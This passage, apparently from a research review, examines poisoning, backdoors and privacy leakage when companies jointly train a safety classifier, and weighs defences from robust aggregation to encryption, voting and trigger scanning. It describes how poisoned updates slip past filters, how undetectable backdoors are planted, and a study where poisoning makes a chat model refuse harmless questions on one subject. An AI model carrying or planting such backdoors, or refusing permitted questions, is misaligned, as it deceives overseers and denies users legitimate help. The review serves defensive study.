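The comparison also puts the older rules at a disadvantage. Both Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues drew three participants from ten in each round. If three of the ten are malicious, 21 of the 120 possible draws contain two attackers and one contains all three, so attackers form a majority in 18% of draws. Over 100 rounds, that is about 18 rounds in which the median and the trimmed mean guarantee nothing.

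Krum is less suited to three updates, because its original guarantee requires five to tolerate a single attacker. With three updates and one expected attacker, Krum would compare each update with its m − f − 2 = 0 nearest neighbours, so every score would be zero. The software must have departed from the standard rule to produce a result.

A trimmed mean of three updates is either the plain average, if it drops nothing, or the median, if it drops one value from each end. But in the first pair of datasets that Ye and colleagues used, the trimmed mean scored 46.0% on the phrase search, while averaging scored 49.8% and the median 48.7%. Assuming they used the standard definition, chance alone produced a gap of at least 2.7 points, so small gaps between rules in these tables mean very little.

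The detector compares each update with labelled examples instead of with the other updates, so it doesn't need an honest majority. This helps when attackers dominate a round. But in a pool of ten companies, all ten can take part in every round, and three attackers would then never be a majority. The older rules' poor scores are good evidence against using them with such small samples of participants, but weaker evidence against using them when every company takes part.

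### Teaching a model to refuse too much

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) did have all ten participants send LoRA updates in each of 30 rounds, but it tested a different attack. The malicious participants taught a chat model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject or group of people.

A single malicious participant made the model refuse an average of 59% of harmless questions across four targeted subjects. The figure rose to 66% when the attacker also altered its own training procedure. Refusals on other subjects stayed below 10%.

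With two malicious participants, the model refused 95% of questions about one political party. The defences barely helped, even though honest participants had a clear majority in every round. The model still refused 92% of these questions under Multi-Krum, and 91% to 94% under three newer filters, FreqFed, Mesas and AlignIns. Its general helpfulness hardly changed and it still refused most harmful requests, so it would probably have passed a standard safety test.

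Al Mamun and colleagues think this attack is hard to detect because a model with safety training can already refuse requests, so extending the refusals to another subject takes only a small change. Under Multi-Krum, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates were, so a filter for unusually large changes would have been more likely to flag the honest updates.

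They also found that existing defences did stop more familiar attacks in the same setting, including ones that used a trigger to make the model answer harmful requests. This supports the suspicion that small samples contributed to the failures in the earlier tests, although this setting also had two attackers instead of three.

Further training may not fully remove the unwanted refusals. In a separate test without federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model on 1,000 harmless instructions about cricket. Refusal rates on the targeted subjects fell from an average of about 90% to between 19% and 27% after 150 passes over the new data. Training that covered the targeted subject would presumably work better, but the coordinator would first have to find out which subject the attacker chose. It could do this by asking the same question about many different groups and comparing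 how often the model refuses.

### Two newer filters

Two methods from the second half of 2026 try to detect bad updates without labelled attacks or a trusted dataset. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines only the normalization layers, whose few parameters rescale the signals passing through a language model. The coordinator stores each participant's latest change to these parameters and computes the median across participants. It then tests whether the current updates form one group or two, and if there are two, it keeps the group closer to the median.

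The test used small language models trained from scratch by 200 participants, 20 in each round. Up to 40% of participants were malicious and trained on random words instead of the correct ones. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text divided evenly among participants, perplexity under FedLNS rose from 1,247 without attackers to 1,282 with 40%. The best of the other rules reached 1,450 under the same attack.

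That is a clear improvement, but a model with a perplexity above 1,000 can hardly write a sentence, let alone judge whether a request is dangerous. Training on random words is also a very crude attack. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adjust their normalization layers to look honest, so they haven't tested FedLNS against an adaptive attacker. They also exclude sybils and participants who return under a new identity.

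The second method is closer to a safety pool in size and task. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), five honest and two malicious participants trained language models to sort news articles and online questions by topic. The coordinator links each update with the ones most similar to it, forming a hypergraph, in which one link can join several participants. A small neural network learns to reconstruct the links, and a participant's updates are given less weight if its links are hard to reconstruct or if its latest update is inconsistent with its earlier ones.

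On news articles, the hypergraph method reduced both attackers' weights to almost zero and kept all five honest participants. FoolsGold, which penalizes participants that resemble one another, also suppressed the attackers, but it excluded one honest participant for most of the training. Across two models and two datasets, the hypergraph method's accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the best of Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust. The comparison did not include plain averaging, so it is unclear how much the attack would have damaged an undefended model.

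The paper assumes that attackers choose the most harmful updates they can within a size limit, but its account of the experiments doesn't identify the attack that the malicious participants used. The results therefore don't show that the method can withstand an attacker who knows how it works. The paper acknowledges that a method favouring patterns shared by many participants may represent less common topics poorly, which is the same loss of rare knowledge that affects the median.

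### Poison from an honest organization's users

All of these defences are ways of deciding which participants to trust. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the case where every participant is honest but holds some data that users have poisoned.

The researchers divided question-answering data evenly among 25 simulated organizations and poisoned 10% of each organization's examples. When a question contained the trigger, the poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. They tested four kinds of trigger on each of four datasets, for 16 combinations. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 combinations under plain averaging, 13 under the trimmed mean, and 12 each under the median and Krum. The other three rules sometimes helped, however. On one dataset, a trigger that consisted of writing in the style of the Bible succeeded 99% of the time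 under averaging but only 8% to 19% of the time under those rules.

The rules usually fail here because every organization's update pushes the model towards the backdoor, so none stands out. Identity checks and reputation scores also have no basis for singling out an organization. Even if the coordinator could find the organizations with the most poison, excluding them would also discard their clean examples, which made up 90% of the data in this test.

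Zhao and colleagues therefore filter the examples before training starts:

1. Each organization computes how every one of its examples would change part of the model, and sorts the examples into clusters according to these changes.
2. It sends the coordinator the centre of its largest cluster, which doesn't correspond to any real example.
3. The coordinator clusters the centres it receives and sends back the centre of the largest group.
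4. Each organization adds this shared centre to its own examples, clusters them again, and trains only on the cluster that contains the shared centre.

The exchange helps organizations that have too little data to separate the clusters reliably, or so much poison that their largest cluster is the poisoned one. Across the 16 combinations, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. In the worst case, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean.

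This defence relies on organizations to filter their own data, so it does not protect against a malicious member that ignores the instructions. Zhao and colleagues propose combining it with a defence against malicious participants. Filtering could also lead organizations to delete honest but unusual data. For example, the first few reports of a new kind of fraud might form a small cluster of their own, and the organization would then delete the examples most useful to the pool.

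### From chat models to safety classifiers

Some of this evidence should carry over to safety classifiers, because a pool could build its classifier by fine-tuning a language model with LoRA, and participants would then send the same kind of updates. In several of these studies, researchers used MD-Judge, a safety classifier based on a language model, but only to measure the damage from attacks on chat models.

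A broad attack may be easier to detect in a classifier than in a chat model. Training a chat model to answer harmful requests resembles ordinary helpfulness training. With a classifier, a participant that labels bomb-making requests "harmless" contradicts every honest participant that labels them "harmful", so its updates should point in a noticeably different direction. This advantage disappears if the attacker chooses a subject that the other participants have no examples of.

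A classifier also has a blocking threshold that the coordinator can adjust, which a chat model lacks. If poisoning lowers the harm scores of all prompts by about the same amount, the coordinator can lower the threshold to match and lose very little. That doesn't help if poisoning lowers the scores only for prompts on one subject.

Induced refusals probably carry over best from chat models to classifiers, since refusing a harmless question has the same effect on the user as wrongly blocking it. A classifier that has learned to block fraud could learn to block one competitor's advertisements with a similarly small change. Although Al Mamun and colleagues tested a chat model, their results are therefore a warning for a pool whose members compete.

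The filter in *ProtegoFed* may transfer least well to safety training. It relies on backdoored examples pairing many different questions with one fixed output, whereas clean questions have many different answers. But in a safety classifier's training data, clean examples also share a few fixed outputs. Thousands of unrelated prompts are labelled "harmless", so poisoned examples with that label might not form a separate cluster.

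The experiments in this section had malicious participants or poisoned data but no jointly trained safety classifier. FGLGuard did train a safety classifier jointly, but it was tested only with honest operators. BackFed's attack on a sentiment classifier comes closer, but Dao and colleagues report no results for the robust rules against that attack. A more direct test would have all ten participants train a safety classifier in every round, with one or two of them malicious and aware of the defence. It would measure missed harm and wrongful blocking separately for each subject.

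## Can contributions be checked without exposing private data?

Medians, trimming, reputation scores and trained detectors all require access to each participant's update. Secure aggregation hides the updates so that nobody can reconstruct prompts from them. A pool that uses its ordinary form therefore gives up nearly every defence described so far. Cryptographers have built systems that run a robust rule on hidden updates, but have tested them on fairly small models, and some leak the data they were meant to hide.

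### How secure aggregation works

Suppose three participants want to add up their proposed changes to one parameter. A proposes 0.2, B proposes 0.3 and C proposes −0.1, so the total is 0.4. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 7 for A and B, −4 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. Within each pair, one participant adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Participant | Real value | Masks | Value sent |
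|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 − 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.3 | −7 + 5 | −1.7 |
| C | −0.1 | +4 − 5 | −1.1 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

When the coordinator adds up the three values it receives, the masks cancel, leaving the correct total. Real systems draw the masks from such a large range that a masked value reveals nothing about the real one. If a participant drops out halfway, the masks no longer cancel, so each participant splits its keys among the others in advance. A large enough group of the others can then rebuild the missing masks.

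The coordinator can't take a median this way, because the median of the three values sent is −1.1, while the real median is 0.2. If C submits 50 instead of −0.1, the total is 50.5, and the coordinator can tell something is wrong but not who caused it. If C submits −0.5, the total is 0 and nothing looks wrong.

The total also reveals more in a small pool. If A and B share what they know, they can subtract their own values from 0.4 and get C's. In a pool of ten, nine members would have to collude to isolate the tenth's value this way.

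### What a single update reveals

Updates can reveal the private data used to compute them. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a coordinator could reconstruct if it followed the rules but tried to learn the data from the updates. One target was a 300-million-parameter text model trained to sort passages into two classes, similar in form to a safety classifier. From the update for a single passage of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), the attack reached a word-overlap score of 90.8%, ignoring word order. With 16 such passages in one update, the score was 60.3%. Longer passages were recovered with much of the word order wrong. For one passage of 256 tokens, the score was 64.5% ignoring order, but only 26.5% when the order had to match.

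Adding random noise to the update weakens the attack. A small amount cut the attack's score against the classifier from 90.8% to 48.1% for a single passage. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word was harder to protect. With noise a hundred times stronger, the attack still scored 71.1% for one short passage, though only 19.4% for eight. The pool might be able to use even more noise, since in a separate test this model's accuracy on questions hardly fell until the noise was more than ten times stronger still.

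These attacks used the update from one small batch of text. A company in a pool would normally send the result of training on thousands of prompts, which should make the text much harder to recover. Companies that share only LoRA updates also reveal fewer numbers.

LoRA is not enough protection against a dishonest coordinator, however. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) studied a coordinator that tampers with the model before sending it out, so that participants' LoRA updates carry their text. The attack recovered short texts almost perfectly from four text models. It recovered 98% to 100% of the tokens with eight texts in a batch, and 42% to 52% with 64.

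The attack also worked under secure aggregation when the coordinator sent its target a different model than it sent the other participants. With 25 to 100 participants, the attack recovered every token of the target's 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens in 32-token texts. The number of participants made no difference because the others' updates added nothing to the total.

The tampered model is useless for its real task. Sami and colleagues argue that phone owners wouldn't notice because training runs in the background. A company probably would notice if it tested the classifier before training on it. Members can also compare digital fingerprints of the models they received, and would immediately see if one of them got a different version.

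### Reading other participants' text from the total

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on secure aggregation itself. It shows that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences from the combined update while following the rules and without help from the coordinator. The participant receives the shared model before and after each round, so it can work out the combined update and subtract its own part.

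In the main test, four other participants each trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 32 short film-review sentences. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. With 512 sentences in total, it recovered a little over 40% of them, and with much more text it recovered almost none. On emails, it recovered every text of up to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens a third of the texts it accepted were wrong.

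Secure aggregation is designed to reveal only the total. This attack uses only the total, so secure aggregation can't stop it even when the cryptography works perfectly. Shrikanth and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat aggregation alone as a guarantee of privacy. In a safety pool, this means that both the coordinator and a member's competitors could eavesdrop on that member.

The attack's immediate danger to such a pool is smaller than its recovery rates suggest. If nine other companies each train on 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens, their combined contribution mixes 450,000 tokens. For a model with internal vectors of length 4,096, that is about 110 tokens per dimension, while the attack's best results came at four or fewer. The attack also works fully only on one family of model designs, when participants update all the parameters. It depends on training the model to predict every next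 word. When the researchers removed the signal showing which word follows which, exact recovery fell from 100 sentences to zero. A classifier that learns only to predict "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't provide that signal, so an attacker would need a different method.

Clipping the updates had no effect on the attack, but every level of added noise the researchers tried stopped it completely. *TIGER* partly succeeded against noise, which suggests that a pool shouldn't rely on a small amount of noise to stop every attack.

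### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

One way to have both privacy and robustness is to encrypt the updates and apply the robust rule without decrypting them. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. But comparing encrypted numbers takes much more computation, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all depend on comparisons.

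Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, replace the single coordinator with two or more servers and let them decrypt disguised intermediate results. For the trimmed mean, it works like this:

1. The servers jointly create a secret random multiplier, r, which none of them knows.
2. Each participant encrypts its update, multiplied by r, under a key that only all the servers together can undo. It sends each server a different part of the update.
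3. For two participants' values x and y, the servers compute r·(x − y) under encryption and decrypt only the result. If x is 1.0, y is 1.2 and r is 37, they see −7.4, which tells them that x is smaller.
4. Using these comparisons, they sort the encrypted values, drop the highest and lowest, and average the rest.
5. Each server publishes evidence of its calculations, which the others check against commitments from the participants. (A commitment is a published number that fixes a value without revealing it.) If a check fails, an honest server refuses to help with decryption.

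The system can also run Krum and FLTrust, which compares updates with a trusted one. Krum seems a poor choice here because it outputs one participant's entire update. Every member would receive that update and could try to reconstruct the text used to produce it.

Kasyap and colleagues prove that a server learns nothing from the encrypted updates and that a cheating server has a negligible chance of getting a false intermediate result accepted. The design requires at least one honest server, and the proofs assume that two standard cryptographic problems are hard. Competitors might accept this arrangement more readily than a single coordinator, since two rivals could each run a server.

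Encryption did not noticeably weaken the rules. In tests on photographs, all three reached about 90% accuracy without an attack and lost little when 40% of participants were malicious. The researchers report accuracy under a backdoor attack but not how often the backdoor worked. Backdoors usually leave accuracy intact, so these results don't show whether the rules stopped it. Encrypting the trimmed mean also won't stop a backdoor that gets past the ordinary version.

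The cost depends heavily on the number of participants, which favours a small pool. These are the amounts of data sent for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers:

| Participants | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 MB | 61 MB | 110 MB |
| 50 | 132 MB | 824 MB | 3.2 GB |
| 200 | 527 MB | 5.9 GB | 26.2 GB |

The largest model tested had 818,000 parameters. FGLGuard, the safety classifier for multi-agent systems, would fit within this range with about 500,000. A classifier built on a large language model would exceed it, even with LoRA. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096, adding rank-8 LoRA matrices in two places per layer creates about 4.2 million shared parameters. If the data exchanged for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to the number of shared parameters, ten companies would exchange about 2.6 GB per round. Companies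 could handle that much traffic, but nobody has shown that the system works with a model of that size.

### Combined schemes that leak

Systems of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious flaw in ShieldFL, an earlier scheme in which two servers compare encrypted updates to detect poisoning. ShieldFL disguised every update with the same random noise. With the values from the earlier example and noise of 50, a server would see 50.2, 50.3 and 49.9. These numbers reveal the differences between participants, and anyone who sees them and knows that A's value is 0.2 can subtract to find the noise and then the other two values. One compromised participant is therefore enough to expose everyone's updates, from which an attacker could try to recover text.

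Wu and colleagues propose a repaired version that also uses two servers. If one server is malicious, updates stay private as long as the servers don't collude, but the scheme can't guarantee a correct result. They also cite privacy failures that other researchers found in two similar schemes.

PRoVeFL has a related weakness because it uses the same multiplier, r, for every participant. According to one of its theorems, the decrypted values look random to any single server, but that can't be entirely true, since the servers use those values to rank participants. The servers can also tell how large one difference between values is relative to another. A participant who colludes with a server might work out r from a value it already knows. Kasyap and colleagues anticipate this and add separate noise to each result. But the noise must be small compared with the gaps between values to preserve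 their order, so the colluders could still estimate r closely.

The commitments are a bigger problem. For each parameter change u, a participant publishes gᵘ modulo a large prime, where g is a public number. Recovering u from this is infeasible if u is a random number hundreds of digits long. But a change rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could calculate the result for each one and see which matches. The usual remedy is to mix a fresh random number into each commitment, but the servers' checks would have to change too. A pool shouldn't use the scheme as published without an independent review.

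### Size limits and trusted hardware

A simpler approach keeps secure aggregation and has each participant attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. The proof convinces the coordinator of this without revealing anything else about the update. RoFL, ACORN and EIFFeL work this way. In the example with three participants, such a proof would stop C from submitting 50 but not −0.5, so this approach has the same weakness as ordinary clipping.

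These proofs can also be slow. In a comparison by Kasyap and colleagues on the 818,000-parameter model, RoFL took 4,742 seconds and used 11.4 GB of communication, while PRoVeFL took about one second and used 16 MB. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because RoFL needs only one server and PRoVeFL needs at least two, one of them honest.

Trusted hardware avoids most of this cryptography. A processor with a trusted execution environment runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and issues a signed statement identifying the program. Participants check the statement, encrypt their updates for the sealed area, and receive only the combined classifier. The program can apply any rule to the updates, including the median, a reputation score based on years of past contributions, or a detector trained on known attacks.

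The pool then has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, with software and by tampering with the hardware. Such chips may still be the most practical option for ten companies that already rent servers from large cloud providers, particularly if the alternative is a new cryptographic scheme that few people have examined.

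### Checking the coordinator

Participants may also want proof that the coordinator returned the correct result. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) adds such a check to secure aggregation. Suppose three participants have the two-parameter updates (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 4), which total (4, 7). After the coordinator sends back the masked total, everyone uses it to generate the same random vector, for example (5, 2). Each participant multiplies its own update by this vector, parameter by parameter, and adds up the results, which gives 9, 17 and 8. These sum to 34. Multiplying the total (4, 7) by the vector in the same way also gives 5·4 + 2·7 = 34, so the check succeeds. If the coordinator had changed the total to (4, 8), the same vector would give 36 instead of 34.

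Liao and colleagues prove that a false total from the coordinator has a negligible chance of being accepted, because any change to the total also changes the random vector unpredictably. With 20 participants and 100,000 parameters, each participant needed about two seconds of computing and 606 KB of communication per round. They also trained image classifiers with about 1.2 million parameters, which were 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate than those trained with ordinary federated averaging.

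The proof assumes that participants send truthful inputs, so EIFL doesn't defend against poisoning. If one company submits a backdoored update, the check confirms that the coordinator included it correctly. EIFL also hides the finished classifier from the coordinator, so the coordinator can't test it for backdoors or repair it with extra safety training. The participants would have to do that themselves.

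### Honest computation on dishonest data

Cryptography can show that everyone carried out the agreed calculation. Participants can prove that their updates are within a size limit, and servers can prove that they trimmed the right values. In principle, a participant could also prove that it ran the prescribed training on a dataset it had fixed in advance. But all these proofs would still succeed if that dataset labeled requests for bomb-making instructions as "harmless", because they don't check whether the labels are correct.

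Proof of correct training would still make some attacks harder, since attackers could no longer submit hand-made updates and could only poison their training data. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, data poisoning required far more compromised participants than hand-made updates did. A small pool would gain less, since the attack on chat models by Ye and colleagues succeeded using only data poisoning by three participants out of ten.

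A proof also can't show that a company's examples came from real users, or that its 50,000 prompts aren't 500 prompts with slight changes in wording. Somebody would have to read at least some of the examples to check, and the companies chose federated learning to avoid that.

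## What protection is there beyond the aggregation rule?

An aggregation rule limits how far a bad participant can move the classifier's parameters, and cryptography can prove that the coordinator applied the rule. Neither guarantees which label a particular prompt will get, but training several classifiers and letting them vote can. The pool can also test a classifier before anyone relies on it, and limit the harm a poisoned one can do.

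### Voting between separate classifiers

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the participants into groups. Each group trains its own model, by federated averaging or any other method, and the models vote on every input. A bad participant can ruin its own group's model but cannot affect the others.

Suppose seven groups vote that a prompt is harmful and two vote that it is harmless. One bad participant can change one vote, so two in different groups can narrow the result to 5 to 4, and the system still blocks the prompt. A third in another group can make it 4 to 5, and the prompt gets through. In general, if the winning label has a votes and the other has b, the result holds against fewer than (a − b)/2 bad participants, whatever attack they use. Cao and colleagues prove that no larger number can be guaranteed without further assumptions about how the groups train.

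A company can also apply this reasoning after a vote. If the vote is 7 to 2 and the company believes that at most two members are bad, it can conclude that the answer would have been the same if those two had been honest. It could send closer votes to a human reviewer.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the vote gets right and would provably still get right with a given number of bad participants. In a test on handwritten digits, 1,000 simulated participants formed 500 groups. With 100 bad participants, certified accuracy was 81% when participants had similar data and about 74% when their data differed. For a single model trained by plain averaging, certified accuracy is zero with even one bad participant.

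A pool of ten companies can't form 500 groups. The table shows its options, assuming that all the classifiers agree on a prompt before any attack:

| Groups | Data behind each classifier | Bad companies tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of one | A tenth | 4 |
| Five groups of two | A fifth | 2 |
| Three groups of three or four | About a third | 1 |
| One group of ten | All | 0 |

With groups of one, there is no joint training, and each classifier is trained only on the abuse its own company has seen. Groups of two share a little more, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need more than two participants, so a bad company can control its partner's classifier as well as its own.

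Voting also discards rare knowledge. If only one company has seen a new trick, at most one of the five classifiers learns it, and the vote goes 4 to 1 for "harmless". The pool could block a prompt whenever two of the five classifiers flag it as harmful, but two bad companies could then block any prompt they chose.

Overlapping groups allow for a little more disagreement among the classifiers. Ten companies can form 45 different pairs, and two bad companies belong to 17 of them. Two bad companies therefore cannot overturn a vote of 40 to 5, whereas with five separate pairs the vote would have to be unanimous. Using all 45 pairs requires training 45 classifiers and running each of them on every prompt. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that voting methods can need thousands of models, and thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

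*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from labels to generated text, and certifies an AI agent's choice of tools when 0.5% of the training data is poisoned. A safety classifier that outputs one label doesn't need the extension. A guarantee that holds only for a limited number of poisoned examples would also help little against a malicious company, which can poison all of its own data.

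### Members who test each other's updates

A coordinator usually has little data of its own for testing, but the members have plenty. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2024), in *CrowdGuard*, designed a system for pools of organizations in which every member tests every update:

1. Each member trains as usual and sends its encrypted model to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator passes all the models to sealed areas of the members' own processors, so that members can test the models without reading them.
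3. Each member's sealed area runs the models on that member's data and records the output of every layer. It looks for models whose internal behaviour has changed in an unusual way.
4. Each member returns a ballot that marks every model as clean or suspicious.
5. The coordinator combines the ballots, removes the suspicious models and averages the rest.

The members don't know the trigger, so they can't see the backdoor at work. CrowdGuard assumes that a backdoor changes the outputs of some of a model's inner layers even on ordinary inputs, when the final answer stays the same.

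In tests on two small image datasets, with up to 49% of members malicious, CrowdGuard found every poisoned model and rejected no honest one. The only exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model. The attackers tried to keep their models' internal behaviour close to normal. In one test, four of the ten members were malicious, and each member held images of a different class. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a large text classifier because they come from small image datasets.

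An earlier system, BaFFLe, had members test only the combined model. This is compatible with secure aggregation, but the pool must discard a whole training round when members detect an attack. BaFFLe also examines only the model's final answers, and a disguised backdoor still worked 80% of the time when Rieger and colleagues tested it. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) also uses honest participants' data to check individual models before combining them.

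Some testers may lie. The sealed area guarantees that a member runs the right program, but the member still chooses the input data. If nine of 20 members are malicious and call a poisoned model clean, two mistakes among the eleven honest members are enough to get it accepted. CrowdGuard therefore compares whole ballots. It divides them into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common ballot among the rest.

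This works well when honest members return identical ballots, as they nearly always did in the tests, but companies with very different logs might not do so. If six honest ballots all differed slightly and four malicious members submitted the same plausible one, the malicious ballot could be the most common. Using only some members as testers is also risky in a small pool. If four of ten members are malicious and the coordinator picks three testers at random, there is a one-in-three chance that most of the testers are malicious.

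*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a later scheme with no coordinator. Each member searches the updates it receives for a small patch that would make the model misclassify that member's own images. A member that finds one asks the sender's other contacts what they found. The patches that different members find are similar if a trigger was planted and look random if it was a false alarm.

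In the main tests, 16 members, two of them malicious, each exchanged updates with three others. When members' data differed greatly, acting on every individual alarm meant rejecting 82% of updates. ARGUS's cross-checking cut this to 14%, about the share that a defence with perfect knowledge would reject. The backdoor's success rate fell from 78.0% without a defence to 6.9%. ARGUS also ejects repeat offenders.

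Testers who lie can shield an attacker by reporting nothing suspicious, or frame an honest member by confirming a false alarm. Biswas and colleagues limit framing by requiring more confirmations than the expected number of liars. If three liars are expected, an alarm needs at least four confirmations, and there must be enough honest testers to supply them.

ARGUS doesn't cover triggers that are natural features of the input. For example, if a safety classifier fails on every question about one toxin, there is no small patch to find, and members who have never received such questions have no data to test it with.

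### Tests before release

A pool can hold back some attacks from training and use them to test the finished classifier. The members would supply the attacks, but none should see the full set, because a malicious member could train its update to pass the test. Results for each subject are more useful than one overall score. If the classifier catches all 300 varied prompts on a subject, its miss rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1%.

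Testing a model on random prompts can't rule out a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester would need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Defenders can also search for the trigger directly. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a language model generate text freely, which may include poisoned examples the model has memorized. It then looks for recurring phrases that change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

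This method relies on the model leaking hints of its backdoor in the text it generates, and those hints can be very rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" can't generate text, so the method would need another way to get hints of the backdoor.

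*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate a backdoor, so a search for the trigger may succeed without finding the exact phrase.

A company can also watch the classifier's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Other researchers have detected backdoored behaviour in test models without using the trigger to build their detector. An attacker who knows about such a detector could train the backdoor to avoid it.

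### Why no test can rule out a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

Their most general construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The altered classifier changes its answer only if small details of the input contain a valid signature. A tester without the signing key has practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, however many they have time to try. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers.

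A stronger result holds even for testers who can inspect all the parameters and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model built on random features, including a network with one hidden layer. The firm trains the model correctly on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Telling the tampered model from an honestly trained one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

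These proofs concern an attacker who trains the entire model. A member of a pool controls only one share of each update, and the honest members keep training the model too. The proofs therefore apply better to a dishonest coordinator than to a dishonest member. They also don't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually leave detectable traces. A clean test result can therefore be useful evidence that a classifier has no backdoor, but it can't prove it.

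"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also discusses ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to have the trainer prove that it ran the agreed program, with random numbers it didn't choose. Another is to train the model a little further, but the paper's signature-based backdoor can survive this. A third is to add random noise to each input, which works only if the noise is large enough to destroy the hidden signal. For text, the nearest equivalent might be to reword each prompt before classifying it. That could remove a trigger phrase, but if the trigger is a whole topic, it would survive.

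### Sharing examples that people can read

Companies could instead share a limited number of examples, with names and other private details removed, and each train their own classifier on them. Reviewers could then correct a label or delete an example, which nobody can do with an update. Each company could decide what to accept, as with the detection rules that SAFE might publish.

This gives up more privacy. Removing names may not disguise a customer's unusual problem, and a successful attack shows competitors where a product is weak. A company could have someone write a new example that uses the same trick, but the new version might lose the detail that made the trick work.

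Reading every example would also take a long time, more than 800 hours for 50,000 examples at one minute each. If 250 of them are poisoned and a reviewer reads a random 300, there is a 78% chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned example, which the reviewer would still have to recognize.

Some poisoned examples are hard to recognize. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) changed chat models' attitudes by training them on examples that looked innocuous. The attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. The main filters flagged at most about 6% of the poisoned examples, even with information about how the attack worked. The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, so honest contributions should weaken it. The researchers didn't formally test human reviewers. They also studied opinions in chat models rather than the labels of a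 safety classifier, where a poisoned label on an obviously dangerous request would be much easier to spot.

Reviewed examples are most useful for sharing knowledge that robust aggregation discards. If one company discovers a new trick, the median will discard its update, but the company can send the others 50 edited examples. The others can check that the trick is real, agree on the labels and add the examples to their own training data. Several companies' updates will then reflect the trick, so the aggregation rule will no longer treat it as an outlier. The pool can keep using updates for common abuse, where there is too much data to read and many members have seen similar cases.

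Neither examples nor updates protect a pool that starts from a poisoned model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns about poisoned model checkpoints as well as poisoned datasets. If every member starts from the same compromised download, honest members have the backdoor too, and even a perfect aggregation rule will preserve it.

### Limiting the damage

To prepare for bad updates, a pool can check members' identities and have them sign an admission contract that requires them to report breaches, keep copies of their training data and submit to an audit if their updates look suspicious. Without those copies, an investigator may have only the update itself, a list of numbers, to examine.

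Staged release limits how many users a bad classifier affects. A company can first run the new version alongside the old one without letting it block anything, and have people read the prompts on which the two disagree. It can then use the new version for 1% of traffic, and later for more. This should reveal a sudden rise in wrongly blocked prompts on one subject, but not a backdoor whose owner waits for the full release before using the trigger.

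If the pool discovers poisoning, the quickest response is to restore an earlier version of the model, but it is hard to know how far back to go. Suppose an intruder controlled one member's updates from round 60 and the pool finds out at round 100. The coordinator can't just subtract that member's updates, because the other members computed theirs from models that already contained the poison. The safest remedy is to return to round 59 and repeat the later rounds without the compromised member. If the member was malicious from the start, the pool has to train again from the beginning.

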